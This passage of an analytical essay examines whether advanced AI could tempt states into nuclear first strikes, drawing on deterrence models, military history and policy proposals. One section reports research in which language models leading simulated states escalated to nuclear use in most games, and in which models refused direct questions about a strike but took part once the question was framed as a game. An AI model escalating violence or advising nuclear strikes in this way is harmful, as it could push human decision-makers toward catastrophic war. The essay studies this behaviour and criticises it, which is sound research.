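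Pimpale answers that AI could make interceptors far cheaper than the missiles they destroy, so the leading country could afford about 100,000 of them in space. He supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. AI could do much of that work, but even if it made all of it free, the companies' total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To make the hardware ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of production. Pimpale argues that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. This is plausible, but he doesn't show that it is true of enough parts.

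Missile defence also has to work against an enemy that adapts. Decoys are often cheaper than interceptors, and hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. According to Winter-Levy, American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

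### Partial success and the time to respond

A strike can change a government's calculations even if some enemy weapons survive. Most academic theorists of deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, because losing two cities would be far less terrible than losing twenty.

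The bargaining model shows how both views could be right. Suppose that striking first raises each side's chance of winning from 10 to 90 percent, and that a full nuclear war would do each side damage worth five times the stake. If a first strike prevented 90 percent of the damage to the attacker, the attacker would still lose half the value of the stake, and some settlements would be better for both sides than attacking. If it prevented 95 percent, the loss would fall to a quarter of the stake, and no such settlement would be left. In practice, damage would fall more slowly than the number of enemy warheads, because the enemy would aim its surviving warheads at the most important cities.

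This calculation assumes that both sides could limit the damage. If only one could, peace would still be possible, but on terms that strongly favoured that side. Pimpale expects a country with this ability to have enormous leverage even if it never used its weapons.

How long rivals have to respond matters as much as the technology. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic weapons usually take a very long time to modify, so AI might find new weaknesses faster than governments could fix them. But the attacker would also face delays, notably in persuading leaders to trust an untested plan.

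Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but might not know that an AI system had become much better at analysing data their enemy already had. Better analysis is therefore more likely than new hardware to give one country a sudden, temporary advantage. Even then, Fearon thinks a planned attack in a calm period is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other.

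### Conventional war

Nuclear weapons would not prevent every war between states with advanced AI, and most countries don't have them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even in those wars, the advantage of getting AGI first is easy to overstate. AGI would make better and faster decisions, but good opponents avoid being predictable, and some problems have no easy solution. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant, yet it could have ended in disaster if the French and British had understood it sooner. AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble.

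Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and nets. An army that relied on AI-controlled weapons would lose many of them and need factories to replace them. Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI in war would gain a real but limited advantage, and that preemptive and preventive wars over AGI should be unlikely if leaders understand this.

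Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once several countries have it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make them easier to hit. Hackers may also make each side less sure that its own equipment will work, which is a reason not to start a complicated operation.

American bases in the western Pacific are a worrying exception. Chinese missiles already threaten them, and better targeting with AI could make it easier for China to disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI is probably more likely to increase the advantage of striking first against these bases than against a whole nuclear arsenal. The United States could reduce the danger by spreading out its forces and using more submarines, bombers and mobile launchers.

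A conventional victory would also have limits against a nuclear power. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Rapid economic growth from AI would not necessarily change that.

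### Attack, defence and war since 1648

Fearon's study of European wars since 1648 suggests that wars are not always more common when technology favours the attacker. Individual weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, so he judged each period by how its wars went. He took long wars with many sieges as a sign that defence was stronger, and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that attack was stronger.

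| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Less than 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars (great powers only) | 152,000 | 38,620 |

By this measure, attackers had a greater advantage in the nineteenth century, but great powers fought each other much less often. Fearon argues that this is because decisive wars are more frightening. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border fortress for years with little danger to his throne. After Napoleon, a ruler who went to war might lose his whole country.

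He illustrates this with a cautious state that values its survival more than expansion. If war is equally likely to bring total victory or total defeat, the state would accept any settlement that gave it at least 25 percent of the territory. If total victory, total defeat and an even split are equally likely, it would demand at least 32 percent. Two such states would therefore both accept a wider range of settlements when war is riskier.

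Other evidence fits the usual view better. Distance favours the defender, and 59 of the 67 wars between states from 1815 to the time of Fearon's study were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about. Nuclear weapons also favour the defender, and the great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other since 1945, but wars between great powers had been getting rarer since 1495.

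Fearon compares only two long periods, in which much else changed. A short war also does not show that striking first gave an advantage. His results are still a good reason to doubt that faster, more decisive weapons must lead to more wars. If AI made total defeat more likely for either side, leaders might become more careful. But that risk would not restrain a leader who was confident of winning.

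### What current measurements show

The United States has only 44 interceptors, which is the clearest public sign that no country can yet defend itself against a large nuclear attack. If that number rose into the thousands, or if a country began to put many interceptors in orbit, striking first might start to become less dangerous for the attacker. Better radar satellites might have the same effect. Pimpale reports that the United States plans to launch the first of a new constellation in 2028. How well it follows ships and trucks will be better evidence of whether mobile launchers can be tracked than any general test of AI.

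Bombers are already vulnerable to cheap weapons. The drones Ukraine used to destroy Russian bombers in June 2025 cost as little as $500 each, according to an analyst quoted in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* in Foreign Affairs. Russia had warned that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could lead to a nuclear response. But the attack did not damage Russia's submarines or missiles.

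The size of the lead in AI matters too. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the systems needed for a disarming strike. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would match the AI the United States started with long before the United States had finished building. Pimpale expects the gap to grow as AI speeds up AI research, so a lead that lengthened from year to year would support his case.

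The most useful figures are secret, such as how often a navy loses track of a submarine it is following and how many of a rival's mobile launchers an intelligence agency can locate at a given moment. Scores on coding or science tests cannot substitute for these figures, because such tests don't measure how well an AI system finds objects that an enemy is trying to hide.

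## Whether fear and haste could cause a strike that the facts do not justify

No nuclear power can currently count on disarming another. But leaders sometimes act within minutes, and a government could still strike because it wrongly believes that it has an advantage or that its enemy is planning to attack.

### The threshold for striking out of fear

By the earlier rule, a leader should strike first only if the chance of an enemy attack is greater than *a* divided by *b*. Here *a* is the loss from a war the leader starts, *b* is the loss from a war the enemy starts, and peace brings no loss.

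If *a* is 40 and *b* is 50, the leader should strike only when more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming. These numbers might describe a war between two large armies, in which surprise helps a little but the fighting is terrible either way. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 100, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A leader who is no more aggressive and no less rational may well then attack an enemy that had nearly a 90 percent chance of staying at peace.

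Each side's fear can then increase the other's. Schelling found that fear did not build up gradually between two calm players who each knew what the other stood to gain or lose. But real governments don't know how nervous their rivals are, and this ignorance is enough to start the buildup.

Suppose two governments each think there is a 5 percent chance that the other is set on attacking. A government that is not set on attacking will strike only in self-defence, when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above a certain threshold. That threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. Nearly a fifth of such governments have a threshold below 5 percent, so they would strike. Counting them raises the chance of attack from 5 to about 23 percent, which is above every threshold in the range, so even the calmest government should strike. Both then attack, although there was a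 90 percent chance that neither was set on attacking.

If the thresholds ran from 60 to 100 percent, no government would strike over a 5 percent suspicion. Even with the low thresholds, a 1 percent suspicion would not cause a strike. So when first strikes look very effective, a small rise in suspicion can turn a quiet confrontation into a war.

The rule also shows how much a leader could lose by misjudging the values. Suppose a country would lose 40 by striking first and 50 by being attacked, but advisers have persuaded its leader that the losses are 10 and 100. The leader sees a 30 percent chance of attack, expects to lose 10 by striking and 30 by waiting, and strikes. The country loses 40, when waiting would have lost it only 15 on average.

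### What leaders believe about AI

In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI arrives or what it can do than on what leaders expect of it. For the AI race to cause more wars, it would first have to give leaders a motive to use force. Deterrence would then have to fail, meaning that leaders decided force was worth the risks. A false belief about AI could both create the motive and cause deterrence to fail.

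Mueller therefore advises the country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that the US government has limited influence over this, because companies seeking investors have strong reasons to make bold claims.

He is still fairly optimistic. Hostility between states has always been common, but war has been unusual, and he finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. He also thinks leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks in going to war. That is some comfort, but the misinformed leader in the example thought striking was the safer choice, and so did not knowingly take a large risk.

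In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that real first-move advantages are rare but that governments often believe in them, partly because armed forces exaggerate the benefits of attacking. Armed forces have reason to do so, since an offensive plan lets them choose the time and place of battle and can justify a larger budget. Van Evera also thinks the belief does harm before anyone attacks. A government that expects to gain from surprise hides its plans and grievances, so its rival may not learn that it has gone too far until it is too late to back down.

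Generals do not always exaggerate what a strike can achieve. In 1962 the American general who would have led the air strike on Cuba told President Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the missiles. But the air force had photographs of those missiles and long experience of bombing, while officers judging an untested AI system have much less evidence.

AI Frontiers argues that the early stages of an arms race are the most dangerous for this reason, and that many people now believe AI rewards whoever strikes first in every kind of conventional war. It also suggests leaders see AI as a winner-take-all contest. Yet Germany's navy remained a serious threat even though the country launched only 59 percent as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many nuclear warheads. If leaders assume that a similar lag in AI would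 leave them helpless, they will greatly overestimate *b*.

Uncertainty is also why Kreps thinks the period before AGI will be the most dangerous. A state that cannot tell whether a new system is defensive tends to assume the worst. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

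If Brundage is right, AGI will arrive soon, but the uncertainty may continue after it does. Mueller expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI once it arrives. During that time, governments would know that AGI existed but not how useful it was in a war, which matters most for a first strike.

Kreps also hopes that AGI could eventually reduce misunderstanding. A government might use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and rivals might agree on common methods for such forecasts. This could help if both sides trusted the results. Kreps acknowledges that leaders might treat a flawed forecast as objective fact, and that small errors could compound as one prediction fed into the next.

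### Decisions made in minutes

Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a nuclear warning and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers. Hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. They use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the target country detects them later, even though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. People under such pressure also tend to settle on the first idea anyone proposes. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first few days, but Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

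Extra minutes are valuable mainly because they allow a second check. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the cases where no attack is coming. If a leader in a crisis already sees a 5 percent chance of attack, an alarm raises it to about 84 percent, above even the cautious threshold of 80 percent for striking. If a separate, equally reliable system then detects nothing, the chance falls back to 5 percent. A leader who had to decide before the second reading would have started a war that the two readings together did not justify.

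The same alarm is less dangerous in calm times. If the leader had thought the chance of attack was only one in a thousand, a single alarm would raise that estimate to about 9 percent.

AI could help by comparing data from more sensors more quickly. But the calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one AI program interprets the data from both, a single flaw or hacker could make both systems show an attack that is not happening, so the second alarm would not be independent evidence.

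Forces that would survive an attack do more to prevent a mistaken strike than any improvement in warning. Leaders who are confident that their submarines would survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, because they do not have to respond before the missiles land.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known test of how AI systems behave under this kind of pressure is a set of simulated crises that Payne, of King's College London, ran in 2026. He used three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to lead two countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

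Payne also built accidents into the games. Once a side was at least threatening to use nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that side's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened. The 21 games produced 329 turns and about 780,000 words of reasoning.

Each model took part in 14 games, counting one against a copy of itself:

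| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games as well, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to threats, so the two results are easy to confuse. The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because Payne counted every choice at or above that level on his scale, and the higher levels include two options that only threaten a strategic attack.

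Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear signal or attack, the opponent reduced its violence only a quarter of the time. Deadlines also seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, usually by holding back, but won six of eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

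Payne's rules explain some of the violence. Each turn, the side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so conceding was usually a way to lose. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, he told the models that the enemy might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In terms of the threshold, he had made *a* small, *b* enormous and an attack likely, so a player who accepted the briefing ought to strike.

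Not every model accepted the briefing. In one game Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, noting that the intelligence it had received had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it wanted to avoid. It escalated later and won. This is only one game, but a good adviser should doubt an alarming report in the same way.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such experiments as war games. Military planners use war games to study how people judge and argue under pressure, but a game between language models provides evidence only about language models. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear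 weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them.

This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts. It would also fit earlier experiments. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reported that older language models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which models were considerably more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now several generations old.

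The way a researcher asks also affects the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack. All nine models tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An official who asked a model for advice in a real crisis might therefore get a refusal, or another response that the games did not predict.

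Simulations like these cannot show how likely a real government is to strike. A president has to persuade generals, ministers and allies who may object. Payne also suggests that fear itself held Kennedy and Khrushchev back in 1962, and that models may lack anything like it.

Simulated war games are more useful as a warning about AI advice than about AI control of weapons. As Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but armed forces already use such models to support decisions. Suppose a model's report raises a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to 15 percent. The report could start a war if the leader's threshold for striking first is 10 percent, but not if it is 80 percent.

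### Human control and better information

Human control of nuclear launch is probably the easiest restraint to maintain, because leaders want that control for themselves. AI Frontiers notes that in China one man, the head of the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

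A government that fears losing its leaders in an attack may be seriously tempted to give up control and build its own version of the Soviet "dead hand". Mueller points out that automating the response is the ultimate way to make a threat believable, and Payne cites experimental research suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. The temptation would be strongest for a country that felt it was falling behind.

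Keeping a person in charge also does not correct that person's mistaken beliefs. Requiring leaders to get confirmation from sources that do not share software or data would address false alarms more directly. This would take some time, so it suits countries whose forces can survive a first strike.

Verification could reduce suspicion before a crisis begins. Kreps suggests that governments could track computing power, inspect hardware and watch for the heavy electricity use of large AI projects. She recognises that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not, and she expects authoritarian governments to be more reluctant to open up. She therefore prefers small steps that each side can check, rather than a single large agreement.

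Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, are more doubtful about traditional arms control. Civilian and military AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors would have to look closely enough to expose industrial and military secrets. They propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that sets common standards, such as distinct hardware or safety protocols for military systems. Outsiders could then tell military AI from civilian AI.

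This might work for drones, where a government mainly wants to know whether a machine carries weapons. It would help less with the fear behind a preventive attack, because a general-purpose model that designs medicines could be used the same day, on the same chips, to look for a rival's submarines.

### Reassuring a rival

The simple threshold assumes that a state loses nothing under peace, but a state that expects a rival to dominate it after an AI race may expect to lose a lot. If it expects to lose 30 under peace, and *a* and *b* are still 40 and 50, the threshold falls from 80 to 50 percent. If it expects to lose more than 40, it should attack even if it is certain that nobody plans to attack it. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war out of this kind of desperation. Reassurance works by making peace look better. If it reduced the expected loss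 under peace from 30 to 10, the threshold would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could demonstrate restraint through costly signals, which make a promise believable by giving the country that makes it something to lose. For example, a president might publicly commit the country to respecting other states' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the US reputation. They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that developers set for their AI models.

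They identify two problems with costly signals. The power shift problem is an extreme form of the commitment problem. If a government would lose 10 by breaking a promise and gain 5 from conquest, its promise is believable. If AI raises the gain to 100, the promise is no longer believable, and an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

The type shift problem is that leaders can signal only their own current intentions, and other people may be in charge by the time their country has the power to dominate. The same leaders could also change their minds once they had that power. Regular elections make the problem worse for the United States in one respect, because a rival has to guess the intentions of presidents who have not yet run for office.

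Foreclosure guarantees are meant to avoid both problems. They are steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to trample a rival, whoever was president and however much there was to gain. The mechanisms that Patell and Guest think might be most effective depend partly on technology that does not exist yet. They conclude that the United States would have difficulty demonstrating restraint if everyone knew it was about to gain such power, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough.

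Patell and Guest think the task becomes easier if rivals are unsure what AI can do, which seems to contradict Kreps's view that uncertainty is the danger. Who is right depends on how leaders respond to doubt about American capabilities. Such doubt lowers the expected harm from waiting if they weigh the possibilities, but raises it if they assume the worst. The American missile scare of the late 1950s gives some support to Patell and Guest, but it ended within a few years, before either side had to act on it.

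Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an enemy serves American interests too, because even a preventive war that the United States won would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable and not simply to win a war.

### Making a first strike less useful

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, "AGI Rideout", that depends much less on trust. They model it on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would accept that it cannot know how the transition to AGI will go, and would prioritize avoiding a disaster along the way and keeping its options open afterwards. It would not slow AI down or try to win the race.

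The main method is resilience, which could work because it raises the threshold without requiring either government to believe what the other says. In the dangerous case, *a* is 10 and *b* is 100. If a country protects its forces, power supply and data centres well enough to cut *b* to 50, its own threshold rises from 10 to 20 percent. If its rival does the same, a first strike achieves less and brings more retaliation. If that raises *a* to 40, the threshold becomes 80 percent.

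Resilience also limits the harm from mistaken beliefs. A leader who wrongly thinks that AI has made a rival's command system vulnerable is less likely to strike if the rival has several backups.

Mueller's chapter describes the practical difficulties of protection. A country has to pay for protection in advance, whereas making a threat costs little unless the country has to carry it out. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may resist adding spare capacity or tightening security if that slows them down.

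Some measures still have few drawbacks. Mueller recommends getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, which would make sabotage riskier and reduce the chance of retaliating against the wrong country. Spare data centres and backup power don't threaten other countries. But they take years to build, and a government that waits for proof that AGI is close would start building when its rivals were most suspicious of its actions.
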